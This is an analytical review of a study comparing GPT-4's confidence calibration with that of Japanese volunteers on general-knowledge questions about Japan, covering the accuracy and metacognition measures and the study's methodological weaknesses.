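Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, used a much larger human sample. They recruited 87 Japanese-speaking volunteers through two of the researchers' accounts on X and had GPT-4 answer the same questions 87 times. The 60 questions tested general knowledge about Japan, with 20 in each of three formats, and the volunteers and GPT-4 rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. The volunteers took part in 2023, but the researchers tested GPT-4 in December 2025, when the model was more than two years old.

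| Format | Right: people | Right: GPT-4 | Confidence: people | Confidence: GPT-4 | Type 2 area: people | Type 2 area: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 73% | 87% | 72% | 95% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Four options | 73% | 88% | 70% | 97% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Open-ended | 52% | 78% | 56% | 93% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

People's average confidence was within 4 points of their accuracy in every format, while GPT-4 was overconfident by 8 to 15 points. The human figures are averages, so they don't show whether most of the volunteers were this well calibrated.

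The type 2 areas differed significantly only in the four-option format, where GPT-4 was slightly more confident when it was wrong. GPT-4's higher accuracy doesn't explain its low area, since higher accuracy normally raises the area. But GPT-4 missed only two or three of these 20 questions per run. If it had had an independent 12% chance of missing each question, the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs would have been about 7 points. It was 3, so GPT-4 was mostly missing the same questions. The statistical test treated the 87 runs as 87 participants, but the result may depend on a handful of questions, so another set of 20 might have given a different result.

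Yoshizawa and colleagues also used a version of Dayan's information measure that corrects for accuracy. On this measure, GPT-4 did better than people on yes-or-no questions (0.27 against 0.21) and worse on four-option questions (0.09 against 0.27) and open-ended ones (0.29 against 0.37). The correction is reasonable in principle, but the researchers divided each participant's ratings into high and low at whichever point gave the highest score, which inflates the scores when there are only 20 answers per format. The measure also counts ratings as informative when they are consistently higher for wrong answers.

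The volunteers could also use earlier questions as hints, whereas GPT-4 answered each format separately. The volunteers answered the open-ended questions first, then the yes-or-no questions and then the four-option ones, and questions in different formats could cover the same fact. For example, the researchers asked for Japan's largest lake, then whether Lake Biwa is the largest, and then which of four lakes is the largest.

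One of the most striking differences between people and GPT-4 comes from comparing a crowd with a single model. Across the 60 questions, people's average confidence had a correlation of 0.83 with the share of people who were right, compared with 0.33 for GPT-4. Averaging over 87 people removes much of their individual error, while averaging over runs of GPT-4 leaves the errors that the runs share. When Yoshizawa and colleagues compared individual people with individual runs, the correlations were 0.53 for people and 0.57 for GPT-4, and the difference was not significant.

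The study is good evidence that GPT-4 was overconfident on these questions and barely lowered its confidence when they became harder. The volunteers lowered theirs by about 15 points on average. But the study is weak evidence that people are generally better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. To test that, an experimenter could use several hundred new questions per format, hard enough that the model misses about as many as people do, and give each participant only one version of each question.
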